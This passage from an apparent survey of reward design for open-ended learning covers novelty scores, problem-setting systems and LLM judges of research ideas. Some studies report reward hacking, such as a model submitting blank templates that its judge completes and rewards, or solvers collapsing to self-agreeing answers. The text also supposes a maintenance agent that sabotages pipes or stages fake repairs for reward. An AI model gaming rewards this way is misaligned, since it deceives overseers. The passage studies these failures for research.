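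Most possible combinations are dull, so the agent needs to know which ones to build on. Tsoukalas and colleagues used a Python program to score each new item for interestingness. To evaluate the program, they counted how many items on a list of known mathematics the agent rediscovered in 60 seconds. The list for elementary number theory had 180 items from a textbook, and the list for a finite field (a number system with only 27 elements) had 67. The approach has the structure of an optimal-reward problem, with interestingness as the reward and the number of rediscoveries as the measure of success.

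The search method, EvoAbstract, used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, to write variations on the programs that had scored best. It also extracted useful pieces of code for later programs to reuse. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared EvoAbstract with random choices, hand-written measures, and the same search without extracting code.

| Way of choosing what to develop | Items found, starting from zero, "next number" and equality | Items found, starting from basic arithmetic | Items found, starting from the finite field |
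|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Hand-written novelty measure | 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Best hand-written measure, which prefers ideas built in few steps | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Search without reusable code | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Rewarding novelty was hardly better than choosing at random. Agents that began with arithmetic found two to three times as much with the learned measures as with the best hand-written one. Agents that started from zero, equality and the idea of a next number reached addition, multiplication and divisibility, and those that started from arithmetic also reached prime numbers. But they rediscovered few of the conjectures on the list. Reusing code gave no consistent advantage, and EvoAbstract's results varied widely between runs.

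The best programs scored general features of a concept without mentioning the items on the list. These features included the balance between examples and counterexamples and the variety of steps used to build the concept, and they could apply to ideas nobody has had yet. But the search selected the programs for rediscovering textbook mathematics, and success at that does not show that they would recognise a valuable new idea. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their best measures overrated the concept "equals", which is useful early on. The agent kept building on it and produced many redundant or empty statements. A maintenance agent might likewise keep returning to a type of repair that was once worthwhile.

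### Rewards that change with the environment

A reward selected in one set of conditions may become harmful when conditions change. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, studied agents that adjust their own rewards as they go, in a simplified simulated ecosystem that starts with 100 plants and 100 creatures. The creatures eat, reproduce, exchange things and die, and all share one policy that keeps learning.

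Their reward function has seven terms: food, offspring, pain and four tradable items, one of which is coins. A weight determines how much each term counts. Every creature inherits the weights from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward of each kind a creature should have collected by a given age. When it has offspring of its own, it compares its experience with these expectations:

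- If it has collected more of some kind of reward than expected, it passes on a slightly higher weight and a higher expectation.
- If it has collected less, it passes on a lower weight and a lower expectation.

Every weight except the one for pain can change. A mother who collects many coins passes on a stronger taste for them, even if coins are useless. But creatures that waste time on coins have fewer offspring, so the taste for coins becomes rarer in the population over generations.

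Bailey gave coins a weight of 0.3 and then steadily increased the supply until collecting them left too little time for eating and reproducing. With fixed weights, all 80 populations died out, including those whose policies kept learning and those whose bodies could evolve. When creatures could change the weights but their bodies could not evolve, 18 of 22 populations survived, and the survivors' weight for coins fell to about 0.03 or 0.04. When bodies could evolve too, 9 of 12 populations survived if the supply of coins rose slowly, and none of 12 survived if it rose faster.

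In other runs, Bailey changed what the coins did. When they gave energy and a better chance of offspring, their weight rose to the maximum of 1 and all 12 populations survived. When they were a weak poison, their weight fell almost to zero and 9 of 12 populations survived. With a stronger poison and a faster supply, all 12 populations died out before they could adapt.

The experiment most relevant to unforeseen problems used creatures that had never encountered coins and whose weight for coins was close to zero. After vitamins appeared, this weight eventually rose to 1. When Bailey introduced useless coins instead, it stayed near zero. The population had learned to value something new only when it was useful. However, Bailey had already written a term for coins into the reward function. The method can change how much each term counts, but it cannot add a term the designer left out. Bailey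 suggests adding terms automatically when something surprising happens, but leaves open how to do it.

The creatures could game this system by behaving in ways that raise the weights and so increase their future rewards. Bailey saw no general rise in the weights under stable conditions and suggests that the need to survive may keep such gaming in check, but considers the question open for more complex environments. Even if it does, this protection depends on letting badly rewarded populations die, and an operator with one data centre can't let many fail in order to learn which repairs matter. Survival also selects for whatever keeps the creatures alive, which may not be what a designer wants from them.

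*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language models. While a model trains on writing and roleplay, an AI agent examines the model's outputs and how they earned their scores, then revises the reward system. It can change the criteria, how they are applied and how the results are combined. Li and colleagues report higher quality and less reward hacking, and conclude from their comparisons that even a comprehensive fixed reward system becomes unreliable as the model learns to exploit it. The agent can rewrite the program that calculates the reward, not just adjust the weights of existing terms, but it still has to recognise which unexpected outputs deserve credit.

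## Can a system be rewarded for setting itself new problems?

A designer who cannot list the problems an agent will meet can reward a second system for inventing problems, and train the agent on those. The designer supplies a simulator with adjustable parameters, such as the positions of a maze's walls and goal, and the second system chooses their values. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a warehouse robot. Nobody can list every way the objects in a bin might lie, but a program can keep generating new piles.

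The two simplest problem-setters do badly. One places obstacles at random and rarely builds anything like a maze. The other is rewarded whenever the solver fails, so it soon walls off the goal and makes the maze impossible to solve. The setter's reward therefore has to be highest for problems somewhere between trivial and impossible.

### Four ways to pay for a problem

One rule accepts any problem within a fixed band of difficulty. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, applied it to obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. POET starts with a flat course and one neural network that controls the walker, then repeats four steps:

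1. It makes randomly altered copies of courses on which the walker already scores at least 200, for example with wider gaps or taller stumps.
2. It tries out a walker on each copy and keeps only copies on which the score falls between 50 and 300. A walker that reaches the end with at least 230 has solved the course.
3. It trains each walker on its own course.
4. It tests walkers on each other's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another one does better there.

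POET creates its courses through random changes instead of training a network to set problems. Its filter serves the same purpose as the reward in the other three methods.

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains the setter and pays it for regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what it could have earned. Since nobody knows the best possible score in a new maze, a second agent, the antagonist, stands in for it:

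regret = antagonist's reward − protagonist's reward.

The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train. If the antagonist earns 0.9 in a maze and the protagonist earns 0.2, the setter earns the difference, 0.7. The setter earns nothing from a maze with an unreachable goal, where both agents score zero, or from a trivial maze, where both do equally well. It also earns nothing from a solvable maze that is too hard for both agents, so the mazes get harder only as the antagonist improves. Dennis and colleagues treat the setter and antagonist as one side and the protagonist as the other. They prove that if the two sides reach a point where neither can gain by changing its strategy, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. They acknowledge that training several agents together may never reach such a point.

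The third rule needs only one agent. If *p* is the agent's success rate on a task,

learnability = p(1 − p).

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) explain the formula *p*(1 − *p*) as the chance that the system has a success to learn from, multiplied by its room for improvement.

The fourth comes from a language model that writes programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the model no reward for proposing a puzzle that it always or never solves. For any other puzzle, the reward is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's success rate on that puzzle, estimated from eight attempts.

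| True success rate *p* | Learnability | Average reward for the proposer in Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

Learnability gives a nearly impossible task the same score as a nearly mastered one, less than a fifth of what it gives the task in the middle. Absolute Zero's formula favours hard tasks. A task with a true success rate of 0.05 would earn the proposer 0.95, but the solver fails all eight attempts about two times in three, and the proposer then gets nothing. On average, the proposer earns most, about 0.65, from tasks the solver gets right about one time in four.

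### A coin toss pays for ever

Suppose the setter's task is to guess whether a fair coin will land heads or tails. The solver is right half the time, so the task has a learnability of 0.25, the highest possible. After a million attempts the solver is still right half the time, and the task still scores 0.25. A puzzle that the solver can learn may also start with a 50% success rate, but its learnability falls to 0.0475 by the time the solver succeeds 95% of the time. A setter that maximises learnability therefore does best to keep setting coin tosses, which teach the solver nothing. Learning progress, which measures the change in *p*, would give them no reward on average.

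Absolute Zero's formula has the same flaw, since a coin toss earns the proposer about 0.50. PAIRED's regret should be zero here, because no agent can do better than guess. But to reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compare the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. If each agent guesses four times and a correct guess earns 1, the antagonist's best attempt averages 0.94 and the protagonist's average is 0.5. The setter therefore receives an average reward of 0.44 because of luck alone.

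Rutherford and colleagues restrict their score to deterministic tasks with a clear success or failure. Zhao and colleagues try to enforce the same restriction by running each proposed program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ. A program that prints a fair coin toss would still pass this check half the time, but Zhao and colleagues also ban Python's modules for random numbers, dates and times, among others.

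These checks cannot exclude every unlearnable task. A program can scramble its input with a long calculation and print one bit of the result. It passes because it gives the same answer both times, but a solver that cannot carry out the calculation has to guess. If the input is new each time, the solver cannot memorise the answers either, so it does no better than chance.

### Generated worlds

POET's courses were hard to learn without the steps that led to them. Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on three of the courses, which had wide gaps, rough ground and tall stumps, with five runs per course. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 that counts as a solution. The walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to move forward and then freeze in front of the first serious obstacle.

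Wang and colleagues also trained walkers on courses that became steadily more like a chosen target, with as much training as POET had used to solve it. This often worked for the easier targets but not for the hardest. Unlike this training, POET also copied walkers from one course to another. On a flat course, one walker had settled into moving on its knees. A copy of it learned to stand up on a course with stumps, then returned to the flat course and eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training. When the researchers turned off this copying between courses, POET solved none of the courses in its most difficult category.

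All these tests used courses that POET had generated, so they do not show whether its walkers could handle courses from other sources. POET also could not invent a new kind of obstacle, because Wang and colleagues had fixed the list: gaps, stumps, roughness, and the height and number of steps. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which introduced a successor, describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity with optimisation.

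Dennis and colleagues trained agents in mazes built by three kinds of setter, then tested them in human-designed mazes that none of the agents had seen.

| Setter used in training | "Labyrinth" solved | "Maze" solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Rewarded for the agent's failure | 10% | 0% |
| Random | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED's agents still failed most of the time, but nobody had told the setter what a maze is. The setter rewarded for the agents' failures built impossible mazes, as expected. In a separate test, the setter could push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers lifted the limits on its strength, the setter rewarded for failure drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

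DeepMind took generated tasks much further in 2021 with XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program varies both the terrain and the rules of the game. The agents trained on millions of tasks, filtered to be neither too easy nor too hard. They earned at least some reward on all but a few of the held-out generated tasks, and those few were impossible even for people. They could also take part in hand-written games they hadn't trained on, such as hide and seek. A successor in 2023, AdA, could work out many new tasks in a few attempts, about as quickly as people do. The held-out tasks still used the objects and relations that DeepMind had built into the world.

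Methods that followed PAIRED mostly replaced the antagonist with estimates of regret that were easier to compute. Rutherford and colleagues checked two of these on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation simulator, spread evenly from never solved to always solved. One estimate did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. The other correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that it also selected levels the robot had already mastered. Much of the training therefore repeated easy levels.

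Their alternative tests the current agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest *p*(1 − *p*), and mixes them with random ones for training. They then generated 10,000 new solvable levels and compared the methods on the levels where each did worst. Agents trained on learnable levels performed best in this comparison, although in single-robot navigation the methods performed about equally well on average over all levels. An agent trained on true regret did as well as theirs, which suggests that the problem was with the estimates of regret rather than with regret itself. But using true regret required the researchers to remove unsolvable levels first. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts the learnability score to choose among generated environments.

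Poor results can come from the network being trained as well as from the choice of problems. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) found that the network can deteriorate over long runs, for example as its parameters grow and its internal representations become less varied. Stabilising the network improved performance on unseen environments without changing the rule for choosing problems or adding experience.

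### Language models that write their own exercises

In Absolute Zero, each task consists of a program, an input and an output. The model must work out one from the others, and a Python interpreter checks the answer. The process can start from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks that they had not used in training. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model rose from 40.2 to 50.4, with most of the gain in mathematics.

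These problems were fully held out, but rewarding the model for setting tasks contributed little to the improvement. On a general model of the same size, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and let the model propose tasks without a reward, the average still reached 45.4, so most of the gain came from practising on checkable exercises.

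Zhao and colleagues also tried requiring new programs to build on old ones, hoping that the tasks would become more complex. But the proposer often wrote a program that just called the old one and returned its answer, which made the task no harder. Extra rewards for complicated or varied programs made no significant difference either.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested the importance of the filter that keeps out ambiguous tasks. Their model proposed Python programs and predicted their output. The filter admitted a program only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice. Predictions earned reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with the model's other answers.

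| | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Before training | 14% |
| With the filter, three combinations of rewards | 67–71% |
| Without the filter, four combinations of rewards | 0.2–0.7% |

Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on incidental details, such as the order in which Python stores items or how it displays decimals. Even a solver rewarded only for the true output could not learn from these programs. With the filter, models also improved on two related tasks, predicting inputs and writing code.

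Solvers rewarded for agreeing with themselves failed in a different way. They learned to give the same answer every time and soon earned nearly the full reward with almost no correct answers. This happened even in a miniature programming language that cannot produce ambiguous outputs. In that language, solvers rewarded for the true output performed about as well as they had at the start.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of tasks to admit matters more than the choice of reward. Their evidence is strong within this setting, but their proposer earned 1 minus the solver's accuracy, so it received the full reward for tasks that nobody could solve. Absolute Zero gives no reward for such tasks, and that rule might have slowed the collapse. The filter is also unusually easy to build here, because running a program twice reveals most ambiguity. When the filter let through even 5% of the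 programs that should have failed, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, though its score on the test problems did not fall until the filter let through a much larger share.

Some tasks pass every such test and are still worthless. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. A second copy of the model, the "Conjecturer", wrote an easier related problem for each of 3,323 target problems that the model had not yet solved. When the Conjecturer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, its problems became long and convoluted over a long training run, and more than 80% of them eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B". These problems were well defined, solvable and suitably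 difficult, but solving them did not help with the targets.

Bailey and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward by a score from a third copy of the model, the "Guide", which judged whether a problem was relevant and clearly stated. This kept the share of "or" conclusions close to that of the original problems. After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model solves in four attempts each. But the small model had made 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes, so this is not a test on held-out problems. The method also still needed human foresight, since the researchers wrote the Guide's instructions after reading the generated problems and noting their flaws. An LLM judge like this can also choose an agent's tasks directly, as in a system called OMNI.

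Other recent work changes what the proposer is rewarded for. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains a model on optimisation problems, such as planning a factory's output. The proposer's reward is the product of three scores, which measure whether a problem is valid, whether the proposer's own code solves it, and whether its structure is informative. The proposer also sees varied examples to keep it from repeating the same small manufacturing problem. The paper reports better results than with a reward based on the solve rate. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for the direction in which a task moves the solver, rather than for the task's difficulty.

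### A plain reward in a rich world

An agent may not need a problem-setter, or any bonus for novelty, if its surroundings are demanding enough. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built ForageWorld, a grid of 96 × 96 squares of which the agent sees only a 9 × 11 window. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Food occurs in scattered patches that run out and slowly refill, and every episode takes place in a new landscape. The reward at each step is

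R = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)],

where "sign" is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The agent earns 0.5 while all four are above 5, half their maximum, and 0.2 less for each one that falls below.

This formula has no term for exploration. Yet after training, when the agent was placed in landscapes it had never seen, it first walked in widening loops from its starting point until it had covered most of the area. It then went more directly between patches it had already found, favouring those it had visited recently and those that had yielded more food. In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) write that they had not expected such a structured strategy. They could predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead from the network's internal state, which they take as a sign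 of planning.

The evidence suggests planning but doesn't prove it, since an agent that follows regular routes is also predictable. Besides rewarding survival, the researchers trained the agent to track its own position, and without this training it did worse in large landscapes. The design of the world also made exploration worthwhile. If one patch had held endless food, the same reward would have favoured staying beside it.

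Still, unlike the operator's list of faults, the survival reward gives credit for dealing with any danger that would lower one of the four numbers, whether or not the designer thought of it. But it doesn't reward avoiding harm that the numbers don't record, or harm to anyone else.

### Setting a problem and causing one

If a problem-setter loosens a sound pipe in a simulator, as the maintenance agent does in act C, no coolant reaches a real server, and the solver gets useful practice. The operator can reward the setter for a thousand simulated leaks and use up only computing time.

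Using the same reward in the building would be worse than using the bonus for new repairs. The agent always succeeds at retightening a pipe it has loosened, so that problem has zero learnability. It would earn the maximum reward, 0.25, by causing damage that it manages to repair only half the time, which would be sabotage on real equipment rather than a problem in a simulator. If the operator loses 40 points for each leak the agent fails to seal, the average loss is 20 points per problem.

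The operator has to confine the setter's actions to the simulator and reward it only for problems it sets there. Even a setter that only writes puzzles runs its programs on a real computer, and Zhao and colleagues block modules that could damage the system.

The separation also limits what the agent can learn. If the simulated pipes cannot leak, no setter will teach the agent to trace a coolant leak, however large the setter's reward. A setter that writes its own code could add leaks, but someone would have to check that they behave like real leaks. If the solver's task reward in the simulator covers only the operator's three listed faults, harder versions of those faults will make the agent better at act A, but it will still walk past the damp patch.

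## Can a person or a model judge which novelties are worth paying for?

The operator of the data centre did not think to list coolant leaks, but would recognise a good repair from the sealed pipe and dry floor, and would see that it was worth more than replacing a fan. Go professionals likewise learned from AlphaGo's moves once they had seen them. A judge decides what a result was worth after the agent has acted, so nobody has to describe good results in advance.

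People are too slow to judge every attempt. If a model trains on 320 research questions, writes eight ideas for each and goes through the questions 15 times, it produces 38,400 ideas. At ten minutes per idea, experts would need 6,400 hours to score them. Designers therefore usually use an LLM judge.

*OMNI* (2023) argues that a language model can help make this judgement. "Interesting" and "worthwhile" are hard to define, let alone calculate, but people have written a great deal about what interests them, and a model trained on that writing may have absorbed some of their sense of it. OMNI trains an agent on tasks that it can learn and that the language model classifies as interesting. Measuring learning progress alone is not enough to choose these tasks, because an agent can make progress on endless tasks that hardly differ, such as collecting four logs after it has learned to collect three.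 Agents trained with OMNI did better than agents trained on random tasks or on those with the most learning progress.

In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model also invents the tasks, whose environments are written in code. The system retrieves the most similar tasks from its archive, and a language model judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them. This relies on the observation that language models are often better at evaluating solutions than at producing them.

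In both systems, the agent's reward comes from the task rather than the judge's approval, so training does not push the agent to find the judge's mistakes, as it would if the judge's verdict were the reward.

### Distance from earlier papers

The simplest substitute for a judgement of novelty is a measure of how far an idea lies from published work. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, turns this into a reward. For each idea, the system searches online for four related papers. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, then gives the similarity *c* between the idea and each paper. A similarity of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The novelty score, kept between 0 and 10, is

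score = 10 × [1 − (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) / 4].

The idea earns 1 novelty point if its score is above 5 and none otherwise. It can earn another point for following the required format. With similarities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.475 and the score is 5.25, so the idea earns the novelty point. If the third similarity were 0.6, the score would be 4.75 and the idea would not earn it.

The researchers used this reward to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, without reference answers. Its average novelty score rose from 49.36 to 62.06. Before training, the model answered a question about how to predict the 3D structure of RNA by proposing to combine two standard components. After training, it proposed a "dual-branch transformer" and a "differentiable physics engine". The researchers consider the second proposal more specific and original. It also uses less common terms, which could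 increase the distance even if the underlying idea were no better.

The threshold offers some protection, because an idea gets no extra reward for being stranger than the threshold requires. But the formula doesn't measure whether an idea would work, or even whether it answers the question. If the search is for papers about the question, an idea about something else will easily pass the threshold.

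Rewarding distance from existing work may even favour worse ideas. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared the research questions behind published papers with questions that six language models wrote from the same background reading. When the questions were based on one background paper, the human questions had an average embedding similarity to it of 0.61, while the models' averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.60. A second embedding model gave the same order. A reward for distance would therefore have tended to favour the models' questions, although the experts in the study preferred the human ones.

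### Scores from a judge

An LLM judge can rate an idea's novelty and quality directly, but it is usually impossible to tell whether a high rating was deserved. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, built a test where this can be checked. Language models propose claims about two public tables, NAS-Bench-201 and HPOBench, which record how well different neural network designs and settings perform. For example, a model might claim that changing one setting helps more when another setting is high. The tables show whether each claim is true.

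Yang and Shi then had Claude Opus repeatedly revise the instructions for proposing claims, keeping revisions that raised an LLM judge's ratings. The ratings rose on both tables and for all three models that wrote claims, but the share of true claims fell by 46–68%.

The revised instructions banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious". Those kinds were most often true, which explains part of the fall. But on HPOBench, the remaining kind also became less reliable, with 35% to 43% of these claims true under the revised instructions, compared with 80% to 96% when the models simply proposed ten claims. A second judge, GPT-6 Astra, also rated the new claims as more novel but gave them lower marks for quality, so its total score hardly rose. These results come from one set of revised instructions, and Yang and Shi do not claim that optimising for a judge always does such damage.

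Some researchers reward a model without an outside judge, using its own confidence, meaning that it is rewarded for text to which it assigns a high probability. The approach comes from work on mathematics. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried it on open-ended writing in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, and the model drifted towards predictable text with less variety and less content, which they call "triviality bias". A bonus for improbable text has the opposite problem, because it rewards oddity.

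Their correction compares a specialist model with a generalist one and rewards text for the information that the specialist adds. A simple version divides the specialist's probability for a phrase by the generalist's. If both models assign a stock phrase a probability of 90%, the ratio is 1, or zero bits of gain. If the specialist assigns a phrase 20% and the generalist 5%, the ratio is 4, or two bits. The full method also adjusts the reward according to how probable the text is. Wang, Hou and colleagues report consistent improvements on several writing benchmarks and on mathematics. The reward needs no outside judge or labels, but it depends on the preferences the specialist has already learned.

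### Matching papers that the model has not seen

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, start from the observation that language models detect similarity more reliably than novelty. They collected papers accepted at two machine learning conferences, ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2025, and removed any that had appeared before their model's training cutoff. They then extracted each remaining paper's research question and, separately, the idea that answered it.

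The model in training, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, sees only the question and proposes an idea. A larger model judges the proposal against the paper's idea, awarding 1 point if the central method matches and 0 otherwise. The model in training should not have seen the paper, so a match suggests that it independently found an idea that reviewers later accepted.

In one training run, the average reward stayed near zero for the first six passes through the data, then rose sharply and settled near 1 by the eleventh. It rose because the model had learned to submit a blank template with phrases such as "... your answer here ..." where the idea should have been. The judge had the question and the paper's abstract, so it filled in the missing idea while reasoning about its verdict, then awarded the point because its own idea matched the abstract. Salimi and colleagues discovered this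 by reading outputs that had received full reward, and changed the judge to prevent it.

Other versions of the judge also rewarded proposals for being very long, vague, or full of irrelevant detail. The researchers compared more than 50 ways of instructing the judge, using 177 proposals from different training runs, including some that had gamed the reward. Seven experts decided by majority vote which proposals were genuine matches. Precision is the share of the judge's awards that the experts agreed with, and recall is the share of genuine matches that received an award.

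| Judge | Precision | Recall | All decisions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| One model, asked once | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

A version with a single analyst reached a precision of 0.906. The final version uses two analysts, both copies of the judge model, which break the proposal and the paper's idea into their main parts and debate whether they match. A third copy then decides. In one debate, the first analyst argued for rejecting a proposal because it left out a proof and an application, but changed its position after the second argued that these were secondary to the method.

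The precision of 1.00 may not hold on new cases. The rates in the table imply that about 56 of the 177 proposals were genuine matches and that the final judge accepted only about 17 of them. The researchers also used the same 177 cases to choose the design, and those cases contain only tricks that earlier models had already found.

The final judge rejects 70% of genuine matches and makes fewer correct decisions overall than one model asked once. Salimi and colleagues accept this because they consider false awards more harmful than missed ones. But missed awards also matter when the agent has other ways to earn points. If the inspection in the data centre passed only 30% of real repairs, sealing the leak for 40 points would earn the agent an average of 2.4 points an hour, and it would go back to replacing fans for 5. Raising the reward to 90 points would bring the average for sealing the leak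 to 5.4. But staging a repair takes only an hour, so it would earn more than 5.4 points an hour if over 6% of fakes passed. The placeholder trick got through almost every time before the researchers found it.

### Ideas that nobody has had

A reward for matching a known paper cannot credit an idea that no paper contains, and it also penalises good alternatives. In this kind of training, the model writes eight proposals for each question and learns from how far each one's reward is above or below the group's average. If only one proposal matches the paper, the average reward is 1/8, so the match is 0.875 above average and the other seven are 0.125 below. A proposal better than the published idea would be discouraged as much as a nonsensical one.

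Such alternatives are common. When Sinhahajari and colleagues had six models write five research questions from the same background as a published paper, even the closest of the five usually shared only the paper's broad topic. The models averaged between 1.00 and 1.33 on a scale where 3 means the same question in other words. The researchers do not count this as failure, because the same background can support many good questions.

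Even so, training a model this way might also help it produce ideas nobody has published. Salimi and colleagues tested this with 30 open research questions from doctoral students. Experts rated the ideas from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written them. The trained model's ideas averaged 3.43 for novelty and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for the original model's. They scored slightly lower for feasibility, at 3.13 compared with 3.29. The trained model also wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it judged most novel, so some of the gain may come from that selection. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may still favour ideas that resemble well-known work over original ones.

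Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInnovator*, use the published idea more loosely. Their model writes a draft, receives comments from a second model and revises the draft several times. A third model sees the old draft, the new draft and the real paper's idea, and scores both drafts. The reward is the total improvement:

reward = [score of draft 1 − score of draft 0] + [score of draft 2 − score of draft 1] + …

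This gives partial credit to ideas on the way to a good one. But if each draft always received the same score, the middle terms would cancel and the total reward would be the last score minus the first. The model could then earn more by deliberately starting with a poor draft, a manufactured problem. The scoring model sees each draft beside a different one each time, so the scores may vary and the terms may not cancel exactly.

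Fan and colleagues keep the comments separate from the scoring so that the model cannot raise its reward by repeating the commenter's phrases. They also penalise ideas shorter than 3,000 or longer than 5,000 characters, because length influenced the scores. Their trained model won 81% to 94% of comparisons with untrained baselines.

### When experts and judges disagree

Sinhahajari and colleagues built a benchmark called RQ-Bench, which contains 1,434 research questions reconstructed from 746 computer science papers. The papers were published since the start of 2025 and are among the most cited in their subfields. The researchers gave six language models the papers' main influences and asked for five new questions each time. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also scored each question from 0 to 3 for how original it was, how well it addressed a gap and how hard it was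 to think of.

The judges generally preferred the models' questions. Two human experts then compared the authors' question with the best of five from GPT-5.5 in 50 cases, without knowing which was which. They judged only which question was less obvious.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
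| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, and with the judges in only 22% to 40%. They found many of the generated questions narrow and too closely tied to the background papers, though phrased as if they addressed important gaps. With only two experts and 50 cases, the exact percentages are uncertain. The authors' questions also came from successful papers, which made them hard to beat. But a reward from either judge would have trained a model towards the questions that both experts liked less.

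Showing the judges the questions side by side strengthened the preference. When each question was scored alone, both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the authors' in 27% of cases. The share rose to 49% when they saw all the questions together.

Sinhahajari and colleagues then asked the judges more specifically which research question was less tied to a single source. The judges now chose the authors' question in 82% and 90% of the 50 cases. Their choices matched Expert 1's views on obviousness in 72% to 76% of cases, and Expert 2's in 46% to 50%. The researchers take this as a sign that the judges had been missing narrowness. However, always choosing the authors' question would have matched the experts more often, in 78% and 56% of cases. The new instruction corrected the judges' general preference for machine-written questions, but the results do not show that the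 judges could tell which individual questions were better.

Asking Gemini for broader questions did not settle the disagreement either. Its new questions were broader, but Gemini, as judge, rated them less original than its earlier ones. The experts still preferred the authors' questions in 62% and 56% of cases.

### Judging research proposals

Research proposals give a judge more information than a single question does. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, each describing a research problem. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each prompt. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

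At first, the researchers' preferences agreed with those of colleagues in 53% of comparisons, barely better than tossing a coin. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% among judgements that the researchers had made with strong confidence. The final test uses only the 92 pairs that had such judgements and whose scores differed by at least two points. The researchers estimate that a human expert would be right on 77% of these pairs.

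A reward based on human judgement would have to score the other pairs too. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the models also had too few resources to form a considered opinion. More time might raise agreement, but it would make human judgement more expensive.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Baig and colleagues point out that two of the models near chance, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Their strength on those tests did not come with good research judgement.

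Showing the models the prompt caused some of their errors. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Given its overall score, this implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt. Baig and colleagues found that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the prompt, despite instructions not to. Removing the prompt raised the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

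Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. It was the only model tested that improved in both versions of the task. Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked. A reward from such a judge could teach a model to please those researchers without teaching it to propose better research.

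*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests more narrowly whether models can tell if a proposal's method is sound. It uses 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. The benchmark covers whether an idea could work, which a judge can assess separately from whether it is new.

### Checking judgements against outcomes

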